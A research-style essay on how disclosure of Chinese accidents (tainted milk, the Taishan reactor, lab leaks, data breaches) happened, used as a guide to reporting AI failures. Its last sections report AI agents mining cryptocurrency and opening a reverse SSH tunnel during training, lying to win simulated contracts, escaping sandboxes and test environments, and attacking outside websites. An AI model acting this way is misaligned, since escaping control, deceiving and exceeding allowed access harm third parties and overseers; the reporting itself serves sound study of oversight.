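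Parents of sick babies had been calling Sanlu's help line since March 2008. Fonterra, which had three directors on Sanlu's board, said it first heard of the problem at a board meeting on 2 August (Tan and Koubaridis, 2008, *Govt helps Fonterra protect its directors*). Sanlu then began a trade recall, which withdraws a product from sellers without warning people who have already bought it.

Fonterra wanted a public recall, but local officials would not agree to one. Helen Clark, New Zealand's prime minister, said the officials' first inclination was to "put a towel over it", according to India Environment Portal's *Officials knew of tainted baby milk*. The Beijing Olympics opened six days after the board meeting, which may have made a food scandal even less welcome.

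*Embassy officials slow to call toxic alert* (O'Sullivan, 2008) gives the New Zealand foreign ministry's official timeline, which can be used to identify where the delays occurred.

| Date in 2008 | Event | Days since the board meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Sanlu's board, including Fonterra's directors, learns of the contamination | 0 |
| 14 August | Fonterra informally mentions it to a New Zealand embassy official in Beijing | 12 |
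| 22 August | Fonterra tells the embassy that it has urged local authorities to order a full recall | 20 |
| 31 August | The embassy sends a report to Wellington | 29 |
| 5 September | Clark learns of the problem | 34 |
| 9 September | The ambassador and embassy staff contact the Chinese authorities in Beijing | 38 |
| 11 September | The public recall begins | 40 |

The recall came two days after New Zealand contacted Beijing. Fonterra had spent more than five weeks pressing Sanlu and the local authorities without success. Clark had ordered diplomats to bypass local officials, which gave the central government a source of information outside the reporting chain. Clark had an interest in presenting her government's message as decisive, but the timing supports her account.

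At least four babies had died and nearly 13,000 children had been hospitalised by the time NZ Herald's *Fonterra slow to speak on milk scandal* (2008) appeared in late September. China's health ministry later counted about 294,000 sick children and six deaths that might have been due to the milk. Inspectors also found melamine in other companies' products, but the highest level in those was 619 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 2,563 in Sanlu's.

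Clark also said Fonterra had been "too reactive from the beginning" and had waited too long to speak. Fonterra's chief executive, Andrew Ferrier, defended the company in the NZ Herald, saying that as a minority shareholder it had to keep pushing Sanlu, while Sanlu followed the procedures its own government gave it. A lecturer at Massey University told the NZ Herald that announcing a recall without Chinese cooperation would have been a serious business mistake.

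Fonterra's staff also faced some risk. Police detained Sanlu's chairwoman, and New Zealand officials helped Fonterra keep its own directors in China safe.

These are reasonable arguments against holding a press conference on 3 August, but they explain much less well why Fonterra waited 12 days to mention the contamination to the New Zealand embassy, and 20 to explain that it wanted a full recall. It could have told the New Zealand government everything in confidence on the first day. New Zealand's officials were slow too, and messaged Beijing 26 days after the embassy got its first hint. The criticism of both seems fair, because parents were still feeding the milk to their babies throughout.

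### The Taishan reactor, 2021

The Taishan nuclear power plant in Guangdong province belongs to a joint venture in which the Chinese state company CGN holds 51%, the French utility EDF 30% and a provincial energy company 19%. EDF also owns most of Framatome, which designed the plant's two reactors and helped run them.

In late May 2021, Framatome told the US Department of Energy about a possible problem at Taishan. CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021) reported that on 3 June Framatome formally asked for permission to use American technical help, because one reactor was leaking fission gas, a radioactive by-product of its fuel. On 8 June the company asked the department to hurry and described the situation as "an imminent radiological threat". It also wrote that China's nuclear safety regulator had more than doubled a limit on radiation outside the plant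 to avoid shutting the reactor down. By 30 May the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit.

Framatome approached the US government because it needed a waiver from American export controls. CGN was on the US Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to named foreign organisations. To get the waiver, Framatome had to describe the problem in writing.

American officials held several meetings about the Taishan nuclear plant and talked to France, but they had not told the public when CNN published its report on 14 June. None of the Chinese bodies that CNN contacted had replied directly, but on 13 June the plant had posted a statement on its website that environmental readings were normal, without mentioning damaged fuel. The Chinese regulator gave a fuller explanation on 16 June, reported in World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*. The regulator said that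 about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods probably had damaged casings. It said gas had leaked into the cooling water that circulates inside the reactor's sealed containment building, but none had escaped into the environment.

The regulator denied raising the limit on radiation outside the plant. It said it had approved a separate limit on gas in the cooling water, but did not say whether that limit had gone up. Framatome may therefore have been right that the regulator had relaxed a rule but mistaken about which rule it was.

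There is a good case that this was a manageable fault and that the plant handled it properly. Reactors worldwide develop leaks in their fuel rods and keep running. The design allowed for damage to 0.25% of the rods, or about 160. An estimated five were damaged, compared with an international average of about one for a core of this size. American officials did not think the plant was at "crisis level", and the International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication of a radiological incident, according to DW. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International called the affair "a storm in a teacup".

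Framatome's alarming language may also have come from the wording of a US regulation. The rule, published in the government's online legal code (eCFR), lets companies give emergency help to a reactor if the department does not object within 48 hours. It covers a "current or imminent radiological emergency" that seriously endangers people living nearby, and Framatome used nearly the same words. Publicly, the company called the leak a "performance issue" and said the plant was operating within its safety limits. Still, a company would take a considerable risk by telling the US government that a customer's reactor threatened the public if it did not believe this.

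On 22 July, EDF said that the readings were below the limits, but that under its own procedures it would have shut down such a reactor in France. It called the situation "evolving" and said that the joint venture had to decide whether to shut down the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF*. CGN took the reactor offline on 30 July but insisted that it could have continued to operate safely, as World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure* reported. The reactor did not restart until August 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage* (2022).

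The Chinese authorities probably did not conceal a dangerous accident at the Taishan nuclear plant. But they published their explanation only after CNN's report, even though the explanation was fairly reassuring. An AI developer might similarly treat a contained fault as an internal matter, and outsiders would then hear of it only if a partner was more worried than the developer.

### How a foreign partner changes who finds out

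| Case | Someone in China or a foreign partner knew | A foreign government heard | Chinese authorities told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songhua | 13 November 2005 | By 24 November (11 days) | 23 November (10 days) |
| Melamine | 2 August 2008, and Sanlu had complaints from March | 14 August (12 days) | 11 September (40 days) |
| Taishan | By late May 2021 | Late May | 16 June (about 3 weeks) |

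Russia had no partner inside the Jilin plant, and its government apparently got a proper warning only after Harbin's residents did. New Zealand found out roughly four weeks before the Chinese public, and the United States two to three weeks before. Both found out early because a foreign company already had the evidence.

A foreign company such as Fonterra has legal duties and commercial interests outside China, and it can turn to its own government. A local official in China can refuse its request for a recall but has no power over its head office or its embassy. In the simple model of the cadre's choice, the company's involvement therefore raises q, the chance that a cover-up comes to light. Local officials in 2008 either overlooked that risk or expected Fonterra to stay quiet.

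The Chinese side had some reason to expect its foreign partners to stay silent. Foreign partners usually want to keep doing business in China, and the police can detain their staff there. Fonterra first tried to solve the problem through Sanlu, and EDF was careful to say that the shutdown was not its decision. Any partners that did stay silent are missing from the record, as are successful cover-ups.

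A foreign government may also keep the information to itself. The United States had known about Taishan for more than two weeks when CNN reported on it. American officials told CNN that treaties on nuclear accidents would have required them to disclose the problem if the Chinese public had been at risk. No comparable treaty covers AI accidents, and the incident channel that China and the United States agreed to set up connects governments, not companies.

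### Foreign parties that could report an AI failure

Few foreigners have as much access to a Chinese AI laboratory as Fonterra had to Sanlu or Framatome had to Taishan. Those most likely to have such access are investors, cloud hosts, overseas customers and people who run open-weight models.

**Investors** with a board seat are the closest match to Fonterra. Someone who owns a few shares in Alibaba learns little beyond what the company publishes. Stock exchange rules can force companies to disclose some information, and CGN reported on the work at Taishan in a filing to the Hong Kong exchange. But a laboratory accident that caused no financial loss would probably not matter enough to the share price to require an announcement. Even Fonterra, with 43% of the shares and three directors, heard about the sick babies only about four months after the complaints began. Since January 2025, US rules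 have also banned or required notice of many American investments in Chinese AI companies, so fewer American investors are likely to have board-level access.

**Cloud hosts** rent out the computers on which a model runs. If a Chinese developer trained or ran a model in a data centre abroad, the host could notice an attack coming from its machines or an unexplained jump in computer use. It would have to answer to the police and regulators of the country where the machines were. But a host can normally see how much computing a customer uses but not what the model is doing, and its privacy promises may prevent it from looking further. If a laboratory used its own computers in China, there would be no foreign host to notice an incident.

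American cloud companies also offer Chinese open-weight models to their customers. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, began offering DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. They could detect dangerous behaviour in the copies they run and warn their customers, but they would not learn about an accident in DeepSeek's offices.

**Overseas customers** are in a position more like Russia's in 2005, because they find out when the damage reaches them. A foreign hospital would notice if a Chinese model started giving patients harmful advice, and a foreign company would notice if its data appeared for sale. Many of them must then tell a regulator. European data protection law, for example, requires companies to report most breaches of personal data promptly, even when a supplier caused them. A customer would struggle to establish the cause because the developer would have the logs. A large customer could negotiate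 a contract that requires the developer to tell it about serious incidents anywhere, including in China, but the developer might still refuse to hand over details that Chinese officials had classified.

**Users of open weights** can test a model without permission or a contract with the developer. If the model contained a hidden instruction to leak data, researchers in several countries could find it, repeat one another's tests and publish the results. Chinese officials could not stop them, and most of the researchers would have no business in China to lose. But they could examine only the released version. If the model had escaped its operators' control during development, the downloaded files might show no sign of it.

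The harm from a late warning is also harder to undo when a model's weights are open. When New Zealand's message finally reached Beijing in 2008, Sanlu could still ask shops and parents to return the milk. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded and doesn't know who has them.

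## Leaks from laboratories and vaccine plants

Dangerous microbes have escaped from Chinese laboratories and vaccine plants, and these accidents are probably the closest precedent for a failure inside an AI laboratory. In both kinds of accident, a few specialists know first, outsiders see very little, and nobody can establish the cause without the institution's own records. One difference is that the state owned the institutions behind the two best-documented leaks, while most of China's leading AI developers are private companies.

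### The SARS escapes in Beijing, 2004

In early 2004 the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China CDC, was experimenting with the SARS virus. Song, a 26-year-old student, worked there on a different virus from 7 to 22 March and developed a fever on 25 March. According to CIDRAP News' *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004), a Beijing hospital treated Song for pneumonia, and she then returned home to Anhui province with her mother. Her mother fell ill on 8 April and died on 19 April.

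The institute did not raise the alarm. The outbreak was discovered when a nurse who had cared for Song fell ill on 5 April. Doctors first suspected tuberculosis. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006), a study led by a Beijing health official, describes what happened next. On 21 April a second hospital found SARS antibodies in the nurse's blood and told the district disease control office. The next day the Ministry of Health informed both the WHO and the public. On 23 April the authorities closed the institute, and Xinhua reported that its laboratory might be the source.

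It took four weeks to recognise the disease but only a day to announce it. A year earlier, officials had hidden the SARS epidemic. The ministry also asked for a WHO team and, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004), gave it detailed information on every patient. The team entered the institute on 30 April, eight days after the announcement. The authorities quarantined more than 860 people in Beijing and Anhui, and the outbreak ended with 11 known infections and one death.

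The ministry had good reasons to be frank. Its previous minister had lost the job over SARS, and a contagious disease with patients in two provinces would have been very hard to keep secret.

The institute's own record was worse. Investigators found that two more people from the same laboratory had suffered SARS-like illnesses in early February. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues note in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) that both went to hospital at the time, and suggest that the institute may have known about the infections and not disclosed them. But perhaps nobody recognised the illnesses as SARS, since neither person infected anyone else.

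Either way, a report in February might have prevented the outbreak, because the same mistake probably caused all four infections. Staff had treated the virus with chemicals to kill it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without checking that the treatment had worked. Similarly, if an AI laboratory shut down an escaped model without reporting it, the fault that let the model escape could remain and let another one out.

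The inquiry reported on 1 July, ten weeks after the announcement. According to Zhang (2004), *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*, it blamed negligence, including a failure to report the researchers' illnesses immediately. China CDC's director and deputy director resigned, and the ministry removed three other officials, including the head of the institute. The WHO praised China's swift response after the alarm was raised, but added that it had not received all the detailed information (Infection Control Today, *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, 2004). Even in this fairly open case, foreign experts received the warning much sooner than the laboratory's records.

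### The brucellosis leak in Lanzhou, 2019

From 24 July to 20 August 2019, a plant in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province, used expired disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine for animals, so its waste gas carried live bacteria into the surrounding area. The plant belonged to China Animal Husbandry Industry, a state-owned company listed in Shanghai. Brucellosis is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. It causes fever and joint pain, rarely kills, and can become chronic if treated late.

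Caixin's *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020) reports that residents began to feel ill around September. But the first people to find the bacteria worked at the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, less than 500 metres from the plant, where two students tested positive on 28 November. The institute first suspected its own laboratory mice and was puzzled when staff who never touched animals also tested positive. Sixth Tone's *96 Chinese Veterinary Researchers Infected With Brucellosis* reports that the institute had made a public statement by the time it had 96 cases, although nobody yet knew the source. The plant stopped production on 7 December.

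On 26 December, four weeks after the first positive tests and four months after the leak ended, the provincial and city authorities published a notice, which Huanqiu reprinted in full. They were open about the cause, naming the plant and the expired disinfectant, but much less reliable on the number of victims. They reported 203 people with antibodies, 181 at the institute and 22 at Lanzhou University, and predicted that large numbers of people would not test positive. They also dismissed most of the university cases as normal for the district, but the comparison figure came from high-risk groups such as people who raise or slaughter livestock, which made it a poor standard for a university.

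| Date | People with antibodies | People tested (approximate) | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2019 | 203 | 4,000 | Yes |
| End of February 2020 | More than 3,000 | 20,000 | No |
| 15 September 2020 | 3,245 | 22,000 | Yes |
| 5 November 2020 | 6,620 | 55,000 | Yes |
| 3 December 2020 | 10,528 | 69,000 | Yes |

The December notice had promised regular updates, but the city released no new total for almost nine months. Caixin published its investigation on 14 September 2020, and the city confirmed 3,245 infections the next day. The authorities had therefore held a similar figure for more than six months. The later increases came mostly from wider testing, since about 15% of those tested were positive in both September and December.

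COVID-19 partly excuses the city's failure to publish the result. The epidemic in Wuhan began to dominate the news and fill hospitals within weeks of the notice, and some Lanzhou patients put off treatment because of it. But the city had still tested 20,000 people by the end of February, so it could presumably have published what it found.

The delay before the notice probably did more medical harm than the silence after it. Doctors told Caixin that brucellosis can very likely be cured if it is treated within six months of infection. For most victims that period ended in January or February 2020, only a few weeks after the notice, which said that people without symptoms needed no treatment. Caixin interviewed 40 residents who had tested positive. Nearly half still had symptoms a year after the leak, and only two had a formal diagnosis.

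Beijing's role is harder to judge. According to the notice, national ministries had sent more than 40 experts to Lanzhou, so the central government knew about the leak by December 2019. It is unclear whether Beijing also saw the unpublished February figures.

Compensation came late too. People close to the local authorities told Caixin that the city had written an internal report on compensation in March 2020, but the first 10 million yuan did not arrive until 24 September. Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reports that the plant's operator raised its total offer from 30 million to 80 million yuan (about $12 million). By early December, 3,244 people had signed agreements worth 24.17 million yuan, or about 7,450 yuan ($1,100) each. The plant also promised them free treatment for life, according to Global Times' *10,528 residents test positive for brucellosis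 in Lanzhou after Brucella leakage* (2020). Eight of the plant's staff received warnings or lost their jobs. These penalties were much lighter than in 2004, when the head of a national agency had to resign.

Investors punished the company more heavily than the state did. On the day the city published the September figure, the parent company's shares fell almost 10%, wiping out 1.68 billion yuan of market value, according to Caixin's *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020). That was 21 times the compensation it eventually pledged. A listed AI company would probably fear such a loss far more than any fine for hiding a failure.

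The brucellosis leak was also easier for officials to keep quiet than the SARS leak. Brucellosis almost never spreads between people, and its symptoms resemble those of flu or rheumatism. SARS spreads from person to person and alarms every doctor who recognises it.

### A leak that made nobody ill

A smaller case from Chongqing may be the best guide to how China would handle an AI accident without outside victims. In December 2020, routine health checks at another animal vaccine company found *Brucella* antibodies in 15 of 23 workers. The city's disease control centre learned of the cases on 16 December, tested all 140 employees and found that 61 had been infected, none with symptoms. The company stopped production and disinfected the site.

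Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022) published a detailed account 22 months later, in *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine*. They listed the likely causes, including untrained office staff who helped to package vaccines at busy times, but did not name the company. They also found that 101 of the 160 antibody tests taken by high-risk workers since 2015 had been positive, so the company had had signs of a problem for about five years.

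The regulators responded quickly once they knew, and other vaccine makers could learn from the paper, but the public could not tell which company was involved. An AI accident might also reach the public as an anonymous case in a technical paper. Chinese AI researchers already publish some of the bad behaviour they provoke in tests, though writing up a real accident would be more awkward.

### Records on the origin of COVID-19

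Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident. Whichever is true, the dispute shows which records China has withheld from foreign investigators.

In early 2021 China let an international team work in Wuhan for a month. Fortune (2021) reports that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought the resulting assessment was not extensive enough and hoped for "more timely and comprehensive data sharing" in future. The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries also criticised the findings. Two years later, Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from samples taken at a Wuhan animal market in 2020 to GISAID, an international database. SBS's *WHO urges China to release all data after new clue found* reports that the data were visible only briefly, but foreign researchers saw them and found signs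 that raccoon dogs had been at the market.

The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens published its conclusions on 27 June 2025. The group complained that much of the information needed to evaluate every hypothesis "has not been provided" (WHO, 2025). According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), the WHO wanted China to provide hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. In an article republished as University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that there can be no certainty without more data. One member resigned and three others asked to have their names taken off the report, according to Global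 News.

China's government said in a white paper two months earlier, in April 2025, that it had shared its information openly with the WHO and that the search for the origin should move on to other countries, especially the United States.

The missing records are poor evidence for either theory, because they include data on both market animals and laboratories, and a government that expects blame may withhold both. The missing records are better evidence that China cooperates less when the stakes are higher. In 2004, when the outbreak was small and nearly over, WHO investigators were inside the laboratory within days. Five years after the start of a pandemic that killed millions of people, foreign experts were still asking for basic records. If a Chinese AI system caused serious harm abroad, Beijing might admit the incident fairly soon and still refuse to hand over the developer's logs.

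### The reporting duty since 2021

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect on 15 April 2021, places biosecurity under the Party's central leadership for national security, so a serious leak is a matter of security as well as health. Article 46, in China Daily's English text of the law (*Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020), requires a laboratory to get approval for experiments with highly dangerous microbes and to report on them to the department that approved them. If such a microbe leaks or goes missing, the institution must act to contain it and report to the authorities. The law also bans anyone from hiding or delaying a required report of an infectious disease, or from stopping someone else from making one.

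As with the CAC's Measures, the duty is to tell the state, and government bodies decide what to tell the public. Because of the permits, health regulators know in advance which laboratories are working with which dangerous microbes, so they know where to look when someone falls ill. AI regulators lack this advantage because Chinese AI rules require no comparable permit for a risky experiment on an unreleased model.

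The United States is not fully open about such accidents either. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes must report releases to federal regulators, who publish yearly totals without naming the laboratories. Dhawan and colleagues also describe two responses to faulty polio vaccines in 1955. The authorities withdrew Cutter Laboratories' vaccine within weeks, after live virus in it had begun to paralyse children. Wyeth Laboratories' vaccine was linked to 37 polio cases, but the report on them stayed hidden from the public and even from health authorities. These cases are weak evidence of current practice because they are so old. The clearer difference today is that American journalists who reveal a leak do not have to worry about a rumour offence.

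### Evidence outside the laboratory's control

A handful of Chinese incidents is too few to show how often laboratories hide accidents. Worldwide, Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which caused cases in the community. The share is probably so high because leaks that infect nobody outside the facility are seldom reported.

All three Chinese leaks came to light through signs of infection in people. A nurse's fever did not improve, and students and factory workers had antibodies in their blood. The institution at fault cannot remove antibodies, and they can last for months, which allowed investigators in May 2004 to confirm infections from February.

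An AI system that escaped control inside a laboratory might not make anyone ill, so disclosure is probably less likely for AI than the biological cases suggest. But an employee can copy the developer's logs in seconds, and the copy could show what the system did much more precisely than a blood test can show how a virus got out.

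## Data breaches, software flaws and AI failures so far

China has had many digital failures, and some recent ones involved AI agents. How much the public learned depended largely on who found the problem. A thief or a foreign researcher who finds a failure can publish the evidence without asking any Chinese official.

### Breaches that outsiders disclosed

On 30 June 2022, a hacking forum user called ChinaDan offered to sell the personal data of one billion Chinese residents for 10 Bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. The seller claimed to have taken the data from the Shanghai police. According to Fortune's *A hacker leaked the personal data of 1 billion Chinese citizens* (2022), the 23 terabytes of data included names, addresses, mobile numbers and national ID numbers. The seller posted 750,000 entries as a sample. CNN confirmed two dozen of them, and nine people told the Wall Street Journal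 that their details were correct.

The data had been exposed since April 2021 or earlier, about 14 months before the sale, according to *Shanghai data breach exposes suppression of 'white-hat' security research in China*, by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. The apparent cause was carelessness, as a programmer had published an access key on a technical blog and the database had no password. Hmaidi and Arcesati, in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*, write that the hackers wiped the original database and left a ransom note before they advertised the data. If so, whoever ran the database had good reason to know about the theft before the public did.

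The authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak, according to Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens’ personal data* (2022). Censors blocked Weibo hashtags containing "data leak" and "1 billion citizens' records leak". A WeChat user with 27,000 followers reported that their post on the subject was removed and that police summoned them. Almost a week after the data was offered for sale, China's main English-language news outlets had published nothing about the leak.

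This silence left the victims unable to protect themselves. RFA telephoned people in the sample, and several did not know that strangers could read their police records. One woman had been getting two or three calls a day from unknown numbers. The Personal Information Protection Law, which requires that victims be notified, had been in force for eight months. RFA also found at least 56 US citizens in the data, including one who learned of the leak from its reporter. The State Department told RFA only that it was aware of reports of a leak, so it may have known only what the press had reported.

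The Shanghai police were an unusual culprit because the police also receive reports of cybercrime and punish people for spreading rumours. An AI failure inside a police surveillance system would likewise leave police officials handling reports and rumours about a failure in their own system.

DeepSeek, a private company, fared rather better after a similar mistake. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a US security firm, found that anyone on the internet could open and control one of DeepSeek's databases. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat history and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek privately, and the company promptly secured the database. Wiz then announced the discovery on 29 January (Crouse, 2025, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*).

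Wiz could publish because it was outside China and earned credit for the discovery. A Chinese researcher would have had more to fear. Wuyun, a platform where independent Chinese researchers published security flaws, closed without explanation in 2016. Industry insiders told RFA that people who accidentally expose an access key risk arrest for "destroying computer information systems" and so are unlikely to tell even their employer. For such a person, c in the cadre's formula includes a possible criminal charge.

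### Software flaws and the two-day rule

China's clearest rule on whom to tell first covers software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. A regulation issued in July 2021 by MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security requires companies to send MIIT the details of any vulnerability in their products within two days of learning about it. It also restricts what researchers may publish before a fix exists, and it bars anyone from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

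The best-known test came within months and involved Log4j, a free program that much other software uses to keep records of its own activity. Volunteers at the US-based Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In late November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing business, told Apache about a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. This was normal practice, since only Apache could repair the program for everyone. MIIT learned of the flaw roughly two weeks later, from a source other than Alibaba Cloud.

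In December MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, as punishment for failing to report the flaw promptly. The suspension cost the company little money, but it showed other Chinese technology firms what the ministry expected.

Alibaba Cloud did not break the ban on telling foreigners when it reported the flaw to Apache, because Apache made the product. Whether the two-day deadline applied is also debatable, since Alibaba Cloud used Log4j but had not made it. MIIT apparently expected more loyalty than the regulation clearly required, so a careful company would now tell the ministry first even if its lawyers thought it had a choice.

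There is a reasonable case for the rule, because Chinese banks and hospitals also used Log4j and MIIT could not help them with a flaw it had not heard about. But a government can also use an unrepaired flaw for spying. A Chinese programmer told RFA that people who find a flaw must submit it to the authorities without knowing what will happen to it. The need to protect users and the worry about spying are both greater when the flaw is more dangerous.

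China's rule on disclosing software vulnerabilities is the closest thing in Chinese law to a tested rule for AI failures that affect people abroad. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds that a Chinese open-weight model leaks patients' data when it reads a certain phrase. The researcher may tell the developer and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). If the flaw counts as a vulnerability, the researcher may not privately warn a German hospital that runs the model, because the hospital did not make the model. Foreign users would have to wait for a public notice, or for someone outside China to find the same flaw.

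A leak that any attacker can trigger resembles an ordinary software flaw, but the rule fits other AI failures less well. If a model sometimes deceives its operators, for example, its developer has no line of faulty code to report and could plausibly decide that the rule does not apply.

### Chatbots and cars

Companies have usually had to explain AI failures when customers saw them. In 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing, from its messaging service after users shared the bots' unpatriotic answers. BabyQ had replied "no" when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. In October 2023 shares in iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, fell 10% in a day after a parent complained that one of its learning tablets contained an essay critical of Mao. iFlytek's chairman said the company had removed the material and disciplined staff.

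Both failures were politically awkward but hurt no one, and the companies acted quickly. These cases are weak evidence of how a company would handle a dangerous fault that was not politically awkward.

A better test is the crash of a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, which hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province on 29 March 2025 and burned, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been in control until seconds before the impact. On 1 April, Xiaomi published a short timeline from the car's data, including the system's warning and the driver's attempt to take over. People argued online about the doors, the battery and the way carmakers advertised such systems. In mid-April, MIIT told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do.

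Xiaomi therefore did not hide the software's role, and would have struggled to, because the victims' families were already asking questions in public. But the company chose what to include in the timeline, and the public could not inspect the underlying data. Robotaxi accidents are even harder to hide. In August 2025 one of Baidu's robotaxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, in view of local residents.

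### Official warnings about foreign agents

Chinese agencies have sometimes warned the public about AI before anyone forced them to. OpenClaw is a free agent, written by a foreign developer, that can operate a user's computer and accounts. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. AI Safety in China describes the official response:

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's vulnerability database | "Relatively high security risks" in some versions |
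| Mid-March | CNCERT, the national internet emergency centre | Hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plug-ins and misunderstood commands |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security | Possible use to spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" |

These warnings circulated openly. People forwarded a People's Daily article about CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat, and posts about the lobster manual got over a million views on another platform. CNCERT later wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

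MIIT, which collects vulnerabilities under the two-day rule, also used its database to warn the public. This is encouraging because it shows that the public can still be told about a vulnerability that is reported to the state first.

But the agencies were mostly describing what could go wrong, so they did not have to admit that a Chinese company or ministry had failed. Many people had also installed OpenClaw on their own computers, and officials could reduce the danger only by warning them. Officials would not have that reason to disclose an accident inside one laboratory.

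The Ministry of State Security has been just as willing to discuss accidents at American companies. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) covers a WeChat article of 17 September in which the ministry described how OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website in May and June. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages there, exchanging answers to test tasks and ways around their restrictions. The ministry's description was detailed and its concern seems sensible, but the incident embarrassed an American company. An equally detailed account from the ministry of a Chinese developer's accident would be more informative.

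### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best evidence that a Chinese developer might disclose a loss of control comes from a team linked to Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from December 2025, describes how the team built an agent called ROME and trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured server. When the violations kept happening, the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

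The agent had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that can let an outside computer bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither helped with its assigned tasks. The team tightened the agent's restrictions and added examples of safe behaviour to its training data.

This looks much like the case of an escaped agent, which the CAC's 2025 Measures probably do not require a laboratory to report. The paper mentions wasted computing power and "clear legal and reputational exposure", but no outside victim. The team published an account of the episode anyway, with enough technical detail to help other developers look for the same problem. This is evidence against the view that Chinese developers will hide any failure they can.

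The disclosure still had serious gaps. The team did not say when the alerts occurred, how often the agent had misbehaved, who controlled the outside computer, or whether it had told any regulator. The account takes up a few paragraphs on training data in a long paper, and the general press noticed it only about two months later. Axios covered it on 7 March in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and got no immediate reply from the team or Alibaba. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, later dated the episode to March 2026, which can't be right because the paper had already appeared by then.

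A team is also more likely to publish a report of an accident like this one, which had ended, had apparently hurt nobody, and gave the researchers a reason to present their new safety data. If someone had used the tunnel to steal a customer's files, lawyers would have wanted to review the paper before publication.

Chinese researchers are even more open about failures they provoke on purpose. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, reports that agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities in order to win a contract. According to Newtalk, the agents were competing in a simulated bidding contest run by three universities and a laboratory at the security company 360. Each model made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of the tests, and American models behaved similarly. The researchers named the models,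 whereas CAICT, a think tank under MIIT that tests AI systems, has usually published its results without naming the companies.

Foreign testers can also do this work without a Chinese developer's help. In August 2026 the US firm Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) designed by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that the model did not try to attack anyone else's website and that Moonshot did not immediately comment. Moonshot may not have known about the test, because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model.

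### How American developers compare

American developers published much more about accidents involving their own agents in 2026, though often late and sometimes only after someone else had made the accident public. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had carried out a cyberattack on it. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the following week that the agent was its own. The agent had escaped from an internal test.

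On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records, but the search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found that case in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

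In another case a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, published first. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) says this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

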